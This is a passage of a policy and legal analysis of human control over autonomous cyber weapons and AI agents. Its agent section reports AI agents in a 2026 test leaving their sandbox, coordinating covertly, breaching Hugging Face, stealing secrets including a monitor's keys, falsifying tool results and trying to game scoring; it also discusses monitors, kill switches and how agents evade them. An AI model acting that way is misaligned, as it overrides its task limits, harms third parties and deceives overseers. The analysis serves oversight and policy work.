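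Some of the eleven operations also probably do not belong in the sample. The paper defines an autonomous cyber weapon as one that selects its own targets from a set and chooses its own actions against them, without a person's approval in real time. Nayak and colleagues leave out SolarWinds because people directed it. But they include Volt Typhoon without identifying any software that chose targets or actions for itself. They argue mainly that no operator could have reviewed the targets continuously for five years, but an intrusion can last that long because people return to it now and then. Stuxnet fits the definition only in part. It found its own way between computers, but its designers had already fixed what it would attack and how. The low scores may show that states kept little control over these operations, but they are weaker evidence of how autonomy itself affects control.

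A high total can also hide a serious weakness. A tool with perfect ratings on the other four dimensions and only 0.60 for Override would score 0.88 and pass. Nayak and colleagues therefore also require each rating to reach its own minimum, which is about 0.93 for Override. This second test matters more than the total, because the threshold for a target with a π of 0.60 falls to 0.70, and a tool that nobody could stop would reach it if its other ratings were perfect.

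The score is a poor guide to the proposed rule in any case, because it measures how much control people have, while the rule concerns what should replace that control when they have less of it. The score gives little credit for automatic stops. A tool with an excellent automatic shutdown but no command link gets 0 for Override and can score at most 0.70. Its built-in limits might improve its rating for Predict, but not enough to make up the difference against most civilian targets. Nayak and colleagues encounter the same problem with autonomous defences, which often lack a real-time override because their value lies in their speed. They leave open whether such systems need a separate threshold that gives more weight to Predict and Audit.

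### Objections to the rule

The rule that more autonomy requires stronger safeguards depends on having a way to tell which of two tools is more autonomous, and there may not be one. A simple worm chooses only which machines it reaches, and a scouting agent chooses only its route and methods, so neither is clearly more autonomous. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues that the US Department of Defense should evaluate AI by how, and to what extent, people retain control over a system, instead of by whether a person is in or on the loop.

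The calculation of residual risk partly answers this, because it uses the share of faults that people catch rather than a scale of autonomy. An operator who approves 240 requests an hour is in the loop, but may catch fewer faults than someone who supervises a single tool. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) argues similarly that, with physical weapons, a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, without clear awareness, does not have control in any substantive sense. Commanders could therefore place a tool in the graded scheme according to how well its operators catch planted faults in exercises. The results would probably be too optimistic, since people who know they are being tested pay more attention than they would several nights into a real operation.

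Another objection is that an automatic stop cannot exercise judgement. Amoroso and Tamburrini give people three roles in the use of weapons: they act as a fail-safe, are accountable for what happens, and make the moral decision. A stop condition can perform only the first role. Wood, a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that people can keep control of a system that selects and attacks targets without supervision, as long as they set its limits and targeting parameters beforehand. On this view, a commander exercises judgement by setting a two-hour limit on a blackout, which the tool applies later.

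Wood's argument is convincing about responsibility, because somebody chose two hours and can be asked why. It is less convincing about preventing harm, because someone deciding on Monday cannot account for a ceasefire on Tuesday. Built-in stops can replace an operator's attention to faults that designers can describe in advance. But when the reasons for an attack change during the run, the stops can only limit how long the tool keeps following an outdated decision. This is a good argument for short expiry dates and for keeping a person involved in any attack whose justification might soon disappear.

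The rule could also encourage the autonomy it is meant to make safer. A commander who wants to remove the command link to avoid detection could argue that a strong automatic stop permits it. Even if the stop kept the risk of each run at 0.5 per cent, the number of runs might grow, because unsupervised tools need fewer staff. If an agency increased its runs from 100 to 1,000 a year, it would go from one accident every two years to five a year, and a rule based only on the risk of a single run would not account for the increase. If the operator caught 20 per cent of faults, the stops would have to catch 99.375 per cent instead of 93.75 to keep the yearly number of accidents steady.

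A limit on total risk would help, as would the bottom right-hand cell of the graded scheme, which stays prohibited whatever safeguards are added. Herpig's 2023 wording offers similar protection because it allows automation only where it is consistent with responsible control, and also calls for additional controls. Without the first condition, the rule would allow any degree of autonomy as long as enough controls were added. The default proposed by Amoroso and Tamburrini is stricter still, because a state could not grant itself an exception. But if an agency is going to remove the link whatever anyone recommends, a rule that makes it add a stop is better than no rule.

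Adams and colleagues hold that a smarter worm is safer in almost all cases. This seems to contradict the rule, since a worm that interprets its surroundings decides more for itself. They could be right if intelligence makes faults much rarer. When the operator catches 20 per cent of faults and the stops catch 50 per cent of the rest, the residual risk stays at 0.5 per cent if faults occur in 1.25 per cent of runs, an eighth of the original rate, so the worm would need no stronger stops. If its greater freedom instead doubled the fault rate to 20 per cent, the stops would have to catch about 97 per cent to keep the risk at 0.5 per cent.

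Adams and colleagues mainly want the worm to use its intelligence to recognise prohibited targets and leave them alone. This use is itself a stop condition, because it limits what the worm may do. But a worm that uses the same ability to find another way in after its first attempt fails has more freedom to act. Adams and colleagues want a kill switch even on a smart worm, so they do not treat intelligence as a substitute for one.

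The rule and their view are compatible if "autonomy" means only the freedom to do more. Designers could let a tool stop or do less on its own whenever it learns of a reason to, but make it ask for approval before doing anything extra. An implant that discovered the hospital's dependence on the plant could then cancel the blackout by itself, but it would need approval to attack a different power station.

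## Whether the safeguards hold for AI agents

An implant able to discover the hospital and cancel the blackout could also make plans its designers had not considered. Older stop conditions suited programs whose actions a designer could list in advance. Because AI agents choose and revise their actions as they go, rules that would have contained Stuxnet may not contain them.

### What changes when a tool plans

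An agent that can choose among 10 actions at each step could follow any of 100 billion billion sequences over 20 steps, and designers could test only a minute fraction of them. They can still restrict what the agent can reach, for instance by withholding the password for the control computer, but they cannot write a separate rule against every harmful sequence.

An agent can also misread the limits of its task. In the invented attack, the operator might order it to gain access to the control computer, intending it to go through the office network. If that connection were down, a script would fail and stop, but an agent might try to get in through the company that services the turbines, because nothing in the order ruled this out.

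Running many copies of an agent at once adds another difficulty. If one copy leaves a file of passwords on a clerk's machine, another may find it and use it for a different task, even if each copy behaved well when its designers tested it alone.

Tyugu (2012), a computer scientist at Tallinn University of Technology, warned early on that cyber weapons, which he treated as intelligent agents, might misunderstand a situation, misinterpret a command or escape control. He thought the complexity of agents' behaviour made these dangers hard to avoid, and wanted designers to verify that an agent understood its situation, or at least to test carefully that it behaved safely. In *Situation awareness and control errors of cyber weapons* (2013), he added that software would become harder to control as it became more intelligent. Adams and colleagues, by contrast, think smarter worms are almost always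 safer.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign it had discovered that year. The operators left most of the tactical work to Claude Code, but people chose the targets, which included technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. According to Anthropic, people also decided when to move from reconnaissance to breaking in, whether to use stolen credentials to go further, and which data to take. Anthropic estimated that people made only four to six critical decisions per campaign.

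The operators therefore approved stages of the operation and left the individual actions to the model. This resembles a scheme that lets an implant explore freely but requires approval for serious actions. Such approval depends on accurate reports, and Anthropic found that the model sometimes reported having credentials that did not work or described public information as a secret discovery.

The operators had misled the model about the purpose of the work. Anthropic could still end their access by banning their accounts, because the model ran on Anthropic's systems.

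### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while they were supposed to be taking a test in a closed environment. OpenAI described the incident in a technical report that August. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The agents also ran without the standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its commercial products.

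METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that each agent had clear instructions to attack one piece of software through one specified flaw, with a warning that it would fail if it used another method. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
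|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Posted the first request on an improvised message board | Nothing yet |
| 26 May | Reached the internet against the rules | An internal team saw some of this activity |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of an internal service | On-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders found the takeover, shut the service down and revoked the agents' credentials |
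| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | OpenAI restarted its cyber tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 16 July | Continued to run in OpenAI's tests | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | Gained further control of OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI received an alert and began stopping the tests |
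| 20 July | Lost their access as responders removed it | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face |

OpenAI's agents ran their first command on Hugging Face's machines more than eight days before OpenAI discovered that they were involved. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and was told they were already gone.

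OpenAI could have stopped the test throughout this time. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, staff received an alert, traced it to the test and still let the run continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or did not act on. The company failed mostly in how it interpreted the signs and what it decided to do about them, and a faster command link would not have fixed that.

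The speed of the response mattered more on 19 July, when responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, the agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's systems and created an administrator account. Some of the secrets belonged to the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, so agents may also attack the safeguards they can reach.

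### Agents acting together

OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart, but METR found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most took no part. If there were 20,000, 3.5 per cent joined. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined. Testing agents one at a time would have greatly understated the danger.

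Many of these agents had tasks they could not complete. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. A state's agents would also be given tasks they could not complete, since planners often cannot know whether a target is reachable.

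The agents had also found a way to produce the answers without doing the work, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not set up such a check. METR concludes that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could get round the check they expected. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions.

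This fits Tyugu's warning about misunderstood situations, but misinterpreted commands do not explain the attack. The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and did not take part, but this did not stop the others. METR's account has weaknesses because the investigators had only six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts.

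Time limits may have helped end the attack. Many agents' runs ended together early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and the attack lost its main coordinators. Hugging Face cut off access the next day. No one at OpenAI had recognised the attack by the time it ended.

However, a time limit on each agent did not limit how long the group could operate. Some agents recruited others that were near the end of their allotted work for experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own tasks. Others arranged for information to reach the board after their runs had ended. On 19 July, agents using a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and regained administrator access. An expiry date would have had to cover both the agent and everything it left for its successors.

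The agents also built a command link, in which a script on Hugging Face's machines fetched new orders from other agents every five seconds. A link like this gives people control only if a person is using it.

Even the agents' own records were not fully reliable. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, agents had falsified tool results. METR saw only small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scoring program rather than people. But an operator who relied on an agent's reports could also have been deceived, and so would need a separate record that the agent could not change.

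### Whether the missing safeguards would have worked

OpenAI later tested agents with the standing instructions and surrounding software from its commercial coding product. In preliminary experiments, these agents broke into systems outside the test less than 1 per cent as often as agents with the lighter instructions used for research models. OpenAI found that its automatic review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. It believes its new monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

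These findings come from a company studying its own products, and it already knew what to look for. An earlier alert might not have led to an earlier stop, given what happened on 27 June.

The more important change may be how OpenAI responds to alerts. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. When an alert calls staff in, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds. A test would then stop if staff were unsure or did not respond, whereas the June test continued because nobody saw enough reason to end it.

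Even safeguards that make each agent a hundred times less likely to attack may not be enough for a large group. Suppose 5 per cent of agents would attack an outside system, and better safeguards reduce this to 0.05 per cent. With 1,000 agents acting independently, the chance that at least one attacks would still be 39 per cent. If agents can recruit one another, others may soon join the attack.

### Other tests and incidents

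Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had entered three companies' systems during misconfigured tests. None of the companies had noticed, according to iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data*. In one test, the setup instructions for an agent using Claude Mythos 5 mentioned a software package that did not exist. The agent published a malicious package on a public site, and the package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, according to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*. The agent then entered a security company's systems. The exercise should have been isolated from the real internet, but that safeguard was missing.

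Unauthorised cooperation is not limited to OpenAI's models. METR notes that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents. It cites an incident report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on unsanctioned behaviour during cyber testing.

OpenAI apologised to Australia in September because its agents had accessed four government websites. On one, a portal for health insurance statistics, an agent read non-public files, though there was no sign that it had reached patient records, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026).

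In October, several AI developers told India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, that their agents had gone beyond their tasks and read personal and confidential records on live systems. Aryan reports in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* that none of the affected organisations had detected this. Agents in separate operations had also found and used the same credential, so stopping one run would not have protected the victim from the next.

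The Eurasia Review opinion article *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* rightly distinguishes such accidents from attacks that people direct. It cites a September campaign against users of PaperCut, a print management program. The security company GreyNoise found at least 440 compromised installations in 48 countries. At one American high school, the attacker gained control of the network seven minutes after getting in, which would leave little time for a person to review each step. The attacker did not get that far with most of the other victims.

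*AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026), published in late October, said the agents had reportedly reached the company's systems through third-party software. In December, the AI company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent that was looking for Perplexity's cloud credentials, but related attacks obtained credentials at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026). Perplexity's success shows that a target can sometimes block an agent even when the agent's operator doesn't want to stop it.

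### What carries over to state operations

The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the Indian organisations arose from tests, research or training, so their failure rates are a poor guide to how often a state's agents would go wrong. OpenAI found that the main model in the Hugging Face breach had been rewarded for some kinds of cheating during training, and that this cheating had increased as training went on. A state might train its agents more carefully and use far fewer of them.

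It would still have to switch off some of the same safeguards, because classifiers that block cyberattacks would block the operation. But it could keep instructions about scope and a second model that reviews risky actions, since these can limit an attack to its target without blocking it. OpenAI's experiments suggest these two safeguards are worth keeping.

A state would also want agents that keep working when their first attempts fail. In OpenAI's tests, agents that could work for longer were more likely to join the message board. Persistence may therefore conflict with restraint, even when nobody is scoring the result.

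The July breach was not a fair test of continuous human control, because OpenAI had staff who responded to alarms but no operator following each agent. An agency with one operator for each agent might have noticed sooner. But OpenAI owned the computers, kept detailed records and could end any run. An agency with agents inside a foreign network would have fewer records and fewer ways to intervene.

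### The safeguards proposed in March 2026

The March 2026 report uses the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents" only for AI systems that can start and sustain a whole offensive operation without supervision. They would need to match a team of experienced hackers at breaking into well-defended networks, and also maintain their own infrastructure, obtain money and computing power, and avoid shutdown. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not meet this definition. They showed considerable skill at breaking in, but OpenAI supplied the computers they ran on, and the attack lasted only days.

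The report includes a fictional scenario in which an agent escapes from a closed test environment into a classified network. Four months after the report came out, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment. So even testing an agent before deployment can be dangerous, and the report recommends isolated environments strong enough to hold a system designed to find weaknesses in them. The environments must also closely resemble real networks, because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave differently.

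To be 95 per cent confident that an agent leaves its authorised scope in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs, testers would need about 3,000 independent runs without a failure. If the agents will work in groups, testers would also have to test them in groups. A test of 1,000 agents that share a message board does not count as 1,000 independent runs.

For agents already in use, the report proposes integrity monitoring, which checks whether an agent's code, model and memory have changed and whether it still behaves as intended. Digital signatures could reveal altered files. A second agent could watch the first for unexplained changes in performance or processing power use. This monitor should be simpler than the first agent, use a separate model and share no memory with it, so that an attacker would have to compromise both.

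METR's experience suggests that an AI monitor may be too forgiving. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face breach, to analyse the transcripts and found that it often adopted the agent's point of view. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent's action was plainly malicious and deceptive. A different model might do better, but the March report acknowledges that monitoring is weaker when no person makes the final check.

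The report's other main proposal is fail-safe mechanisms. One is a hidden trigger that only the operator knows. The operator would have to send it anonymously, and the agent must not be able to recognise or disable it. Another is automatic self-destruction, which the monitor would start if it detected tampering or abnormal behaviour. This could work without a command link.

The report says automatic shutdown should err on the side of ending the operation, even if operators achieve their aims less often as a result. Suppose a monitor checks an agent every hour and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 checks. Over 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 51 per cent, so false alarms would end about half of all month-long operations.

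### Stops inside and outside the agent

The monitor and the self-destruct mechanism are internal stops, which are part of the agent or run beside it on the same machine. An external stop takes away something the agent needs, such as credentials, computing power or a network connection. In July, OpenAI relied on external stops, none of which required the agents to obey an order. It ended the tests, disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts they had created, and locked away the model's files.

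External stops work only on what the operator knows about. On 5 July, OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials and closed the service they had taken over, but agents were back on the internet three days later. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything using the model family was shut down, but they found another version on 29 July.

An operator has fewer ways to stop an agent that runs on computers it has broken into. If the model runs on the operator's servers, the operator can switch it off there, and a small script left in the victim's network will receive no more instructions, though it may still finish its last one. If the whole model runs on the victim's computer, the operator cannot cut off its computing power, because the victim is supplying it.

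| Stop | Who can use it | If the whole agent runs on a captured machine |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor with automatic shutdown (internal) | Nobody needs to act | Available, unless the agent or an attacker has disabled it |
| Hidden trigger (internal) | The operator | Available if the signal can reach the agent |
| Ending the model's computing power (external) | The operator or the company that runs the model | Unavailable |
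| Revoking credentials (external) | Whoever issued them | Can prevent further access, but does not end the program |
| Disconnecting or cleaning the machine (external) | The machine's owner | Available once the owner detects the agent |

The March report also suggests that cloud companies and financial institutions could deny computing power and money to hostile agents. These measures would be outside the operator's control, which is useful if the operator is the problem, but they would not affect an agent that ran entirely on captured machines. The owners of those machines could disconnect them, but the organisations in the Indian cases did not know that any of their machines needed disconnecting.

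An operator who wants to keep an external stop should therefore run the model on computers they control and accept the risk of exposure from the command link. Moving the model into the target network leaves the operator dependent on internal stops.

According to the March report, many of those stops rely on immature or untested technology. Few are certain to work once an agent faces skilled opponents, and an agent built to defeat other people's security measures may also defeat those placed on it. The report calls for further research, along with legal and policy controls. It concludes that if developers cannot meet its standards, the danger of losing control probably makes such agents unjustifiable for high-risk uses.

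## What law and military policy require

Legal limits on autonomous cyber tools would have to build on rules that states wrote for soldiers and conventional weapons. No treaty in force expressly requires continuous human control of a cyber tool. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to limit harm to civilians, and in peacetime states must not interfere unlawfully with one another. An attacker must sometimes keep control of the tool to meet these duties, but in other cases a well-tested tool that checks for a narrowly defined target may be enough.

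### Attacks during an armed conflict

The main duties come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the basic duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution as customary international law.

| Duty | Before release | During the run |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Choose a military target, and a tool that people can aim at it and whose effects they can limit | Keep the tool from attacking anything else |
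| Proportionality | Compare the expected civilian harm with the expected military advantage, and do not attack if the harm would be excessive | Reconsider if new information arrives |
| Precautions | Do everything feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, and warn civilians if circumstances permit | Cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm would be excessive |
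| Weapons review | Determine whether international law would forbid the tool's use in some or all circumstances | No separate duty, though a major change to the tool may call for a new review |

Most of these duties apply only to "attacks", which the protocol defines as acts of violence against the adversary. Spying on the utility's office network would not be an attack, but wrecking its generator would. Governments disagree about whether a two-hour blackout that damages nothing is an attack, because some count a loss of function as violence and others require physical damage.

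The plant in the invented case could be a lawful target because it powers an air-defence radar, even though it also serves civilians. The planners would have to weigh the danger to the hospital's patients if they expected it or reasonably should have expected it. The law judges them on the information reasonably available at the time, so not knowing about the hospital might excuse them, though the excuse would be weak if nobody had checked who bought the plant's electricity.

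The duty to cancel or suspend an attack comes closest to requiring continuous control. It applies when a problem "becomes apparent". On a narrow reading, a commander who releases a tool without a command link will rarely have this duty, because few problems will become apparent without reports. On a broader reading, the feasible precautions a commander must take before an attack include keeping the ability to cancel it.

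Armies lawfully fire artillery shells that nobody can recall, which gives the narrow reading some support. But a shell lands within minutes, while an implant may wait for months, during which the enemy may move the radar or a new hospital may open. The case for a link or an early expiry date therefore grows stronger the longer an implant runs, because the comparison with a shell becomes weaker.

States generally understand "feasible" to mean practicable given both humanitarian and military considerations, so secrecy can affect what is feasible. A commander could argue that hourly contact would expose the implant and ruin the attack. That argument justifies reducing contact more easily than eliminating it, and it could never justify excessive harm to civilians.

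Weapons review happens earliest and is hard to apply to AI agents. Lawyers can review a fixed script once, but an agent that receives a new model may no longer be the tool they approved. Section 396 of Title 10 of the US Code requires the Department of Defense to report the results of its legal reviews of cyber weapons to Congress every quarter. The department must also report the use of such a weapon within 48 hours, except for covert action.

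### Operations in peacetime

States conduct most of their cyber operations outside armed conflict, where the main legal questions are whether an operation violates another state's sovereignty or unlawfully intervenes in its affairs. Lawyers often turn to the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a nonbinding study by a group of international experts. According to Herpig, the experts agreed that international law does not prohibit espionage as such, though the way a state spies may be unlawful. For example, they consider it a violation of sovereignty if a state's agent enters another country and plants malware with a USB stick.

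Michael Schmitt, who led the Tallinn project, applies these rules to autonomous tools in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention* (2020). In his view, a state can violate another's sovereignty unintentionally, such as by damaging equipment on its territory, but unlawful intervention requires an attempt to coerce another state in a matter it is entitled to decide, such as how it runs its elections. If a worm aimed at one country spread to another and disabled a port, it could violate the second country's sovereignty without being an unlawful intervention there.

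The British government said in 2018 that it did not accept a separate rule of sovereignty for cyber operations. If that view is right, a worm that escaped by accident might not break international law unless the damage was serious enough to count as a use of force. The disagreement matters especially for autonomous tools, since nobody may have intended their worst effects.

UN member states have also agreed on voluntary norms, including one against intentionally damaging critical infrastructure. Herpig points out that critical infrastructure has no agreed definition. Under German law, only some hospitals qualify, so an operation that disabled a smaller one might comply with the wording of the norm and still kill patients. Because the norm covers only intentional damage, it also offers weak protection against a worm that escapes.

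### Automatic counter-attacks

The legal scholar Samuli Haataja distinguishes between offensive tools whose effects a state has planned and systems that counter-attack automatically. Officials can assess a particular target before they release an offensive tool. When they switch on a system like the alleged version of MonsterMind, they choose only what triggers a response, and the target depends on where the next attack seems to come from.

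An automatic system would have difficulty meeting the legal conditions for striking back. Outside armed conflict, a state may sometimes respond to another state's breach of international law with a countermeasure, an act that would otherwise be unlawful. It must direct the countermeasure at the state responsible and keep it proportionate to the injury. An attacker who routed traffic through a hospital in a third country could lead an automatic system to strike the hospital.

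In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold* (2020), Peter Margulies argues that only autonomous agents may be fast enough to defend a network, but that they cannot judge context as proportionality requires. He still opposes a broad ban on them because it would favour states that attack first and break the law. His argument is strong for responses inside the defender's own network, such as blocking traffic. It is weaker for destructive counter-attacks, because a defender who has blocked the traffic can often wait until the next day to decide whether to retaliate.

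### Why the state remains responsible

A state cannot avoid responsibility by pointing out that its tool chose the target. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules of state responsibility in 2001, and courts often treat them as customary law. Under these rules, an act by a state organ counts as an act of the state, even when the organ exceeds its authority. A military unit is such an organ, so a court can judge the unit's decision to release a worm without asking whether the worm itself acted for the state.

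The general rules do not require fault either, although particular prohibitions may. A state could hardly argue that it had no control over the worm, because it cannot claim force majeure if it caused the situation or accepted the risk of it.

If a private group releases the tool, however, the victim must usually show that the state instructed the group, or directed or controlled the operation. Herpig cites Chinese contractors that worked under broad direction and partly without the government's knowledge. A government may therefore escape legal responsibility more easily when it supervises an operation loosely. Herpig counts such outsourcing as a lack of operational control, whether or not the state is legally responsible.

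### Why it is harder to hold a commander responsible

Criminal responsibility depends on what a particular person did and knew. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, explain that a commander directly commits a war crime by releasing a tool in order to kill civilians, or by releasing it knowing that it will kill them in the ordinary course of events. But the International Criminal Court does not normally convict people for recklessness, so a commander who merely accepts a serious risk that an adaptive tool will choose civilian targets might escape direct responsibility.

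Buchan and Tsagourias turn instead to command responsibility, under which commanders answer for failing to prevent or repress their subordinates' crimes. A court must find that the commander had effective control over the subordinates, knew or should have known of the crimes, and did not take necessary and reasonable measures. Buchan and Tsagourias propose treating the tool as the subordinate. Like a soldier, it works within a system of orders and supervision but has some freedom in how it carries them out.

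Whether the commander has effective control depends largely on the tool's design. Limits on its targets, networks and running time are evidence of control, as are live monitoring and an abort command. Control is doubtful if the tool acts too fast for anyone to intervene or, like Stuxnet, runs in a closed network. Buchan and Tsagourias also argue that the commander's duty to control the tool continues after its release, even if its programming was sound.

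This duty covers only measures within the commander's power, so it does not amount to a requirement of continuous human control. A commander who gave up the command link would have less control afterwards and so might be less exposed to prosecution. Buchan and Tsagourias partly close this loophole by arguing that a reasonable commander would not use a tool in an environment where they had no control over it, could not reliably predict its behaviour or had not tested it. Read strictly, this standard would rule out tools like Stuxnet.

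A commander's knowledge may depend on the tool's reports. If a tool reports that it has selected a civilian network and then attacks it, a court can infer that the commander knew. That inference is harder if the reports were unintelligible or the attack followed almost instantly. Commanders might therefore prefer fewer reports, but the International Criminal Court's "should have known" standard requires them to look for information. Earlier tribunals required only that commanders act on information they already had.

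Buchan and Tsagourias say that a failed exercise or a security company's warning could be enough to put a commander on notice. Commanders must also question what the tool reports, and cannot plead ignorance of the technology. If they allow automatic software updates, they must limit which ones the tool can install. After the Hugging Face breach, a commander who used similar agents would find it hard to deny having been warned that the agents might leave their assigned task.

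Commanders are expected to test the tool, protect it from tampering, limit where and how long it can run, and supervise it in real time. If a tool in a closed network is about to commit a crime, the commander may have to tell the enemy that the tool is there. The enemy could then disconnect the machine, which might be the only way to stop the tool. But the enemy would also learn that its network was compromised, so commanders would have a strong reason to avoid situations where this duty could arise.

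The comparison between a tool and a soldier is open to challenge because a program cannot fear punishment or, on the ordinary view, form the intention that many war crimes require. A court might therefore find that the tool, as the supposed subordinate, had committed no crime for which the commander could be held responsible.

AI agents create another difficulty for command responsibility. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that it cannot arise when a rogue tool pursues its own goal outside the framework of command. They do not, however, regard a tool as disobedient when it departs from its instructions because it has processed information differently. But many of OpenAI's agents recognised that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task and took part anyway. If a state's agents did the same, the commander's lawyers could call them rogue, and command responsibility would not apply in a case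 where people might most want it to.

Several people can also be involved without any of them being held responsible. A programmer in the chain of command usually supports the commander's control without having control of their own, though an outside programmer might share it in exceptional cases. Manufacturers may face civil claims for damages, but not command responsibility. International courts have also declined to hold commanders responsible for crimes committed under a predecessor. Buchan and Tsagourias think a new commander should have a duty to deal with those crimes. If three commanders in turn inherit the same implant, whether anyone is held responsible for it could depend on that duty.

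### Directive 3000.09

The best-known American policy on autonomous weapons leaves out cyber tools, although military policy could set clearer requirements than the law. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) excluded them. Its replacement, the department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous "cyberspace capabilities", as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) noted.

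Even for physical weapons, the 2023 directive requires designers to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", not continuous control. People may exercise some of that judgement before launch. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its operators intended, it must stop or prompt them for further input. This requirement resembles a stop condition in an implant.

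The directive's approval process also follows the rule that more autonomy requires stronger safeguards. The added safeguard is more scrutiny rather than a stronger automatic stop. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the armed forces receive them. Semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised defensive systems do not need this review.

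Some rules of this kind still apply to American cyber tools. The directive quotes the department's 2020 ethical principles for AI, which are worded to cover its AI capabilities in general. One principle calls for the ability to deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. As worded, it would apply to an AI agent in a foreign network but not to a fixed program such as Stuxnet.

The 2023 text is the latest confirmed version of the directive, but the directive may have changed since. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, dated 5 June 2026, the president ordered the department to update it within 90 days, by 3 September. It is unclear whether the department did so, or whether a new version would still exclude cyber tools.

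The memorandum itself has no exception for cyber tools. It also covers intelligence agencies, whereas the 2023 directive does not apply to the CIA, as Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out. The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor their operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". An AI implant on an isolated network would have difficulty meeting that definition. However, nobody can enforce the memorandum in court, and it provides for a classified annex.

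The White House also wants to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on unless the government knows and approves. This would remove an outside check on the government, because a provider could no longer cut off a government operation on its own, as Anthropic could when it discovered the 2025 espionage campaign. The government itself could still stop the tool.

American military doctrine is also moving towards less direct control. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The new text envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the armed forces may eventually need fully autonomous ones. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

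Congress has considered stricter rules. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate committee's draft defence bill that would require covered systems to have human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of how they selected targets. The House committee's version gave the Pentagon more discretion. As of summer 2026, it was unclear whether the Senate provisions would become law or whether they would cover cyber tools.

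### Who may authorise an autonomous tool's actions

The US Secretary of Defense directs the military's cyber operations, but the NSA and the CIA have their own doctrines. Herpig warns against giving any agency enough freedom to plan and carry out operations without clear oversight. An autonomous tool extends delegation further, because software may make the final decision.

One proposal is to limit delegated authority according to the effects of an action. In the invented case, the operator might have authority to copy files, and the commander might have authority to interrupt a service briefly if the tool could restore it. Only the minister could approve physical damage or a danger to life. The tool would pause before any action that exceeded the authority given for that stage and wait for the right person to approve it.

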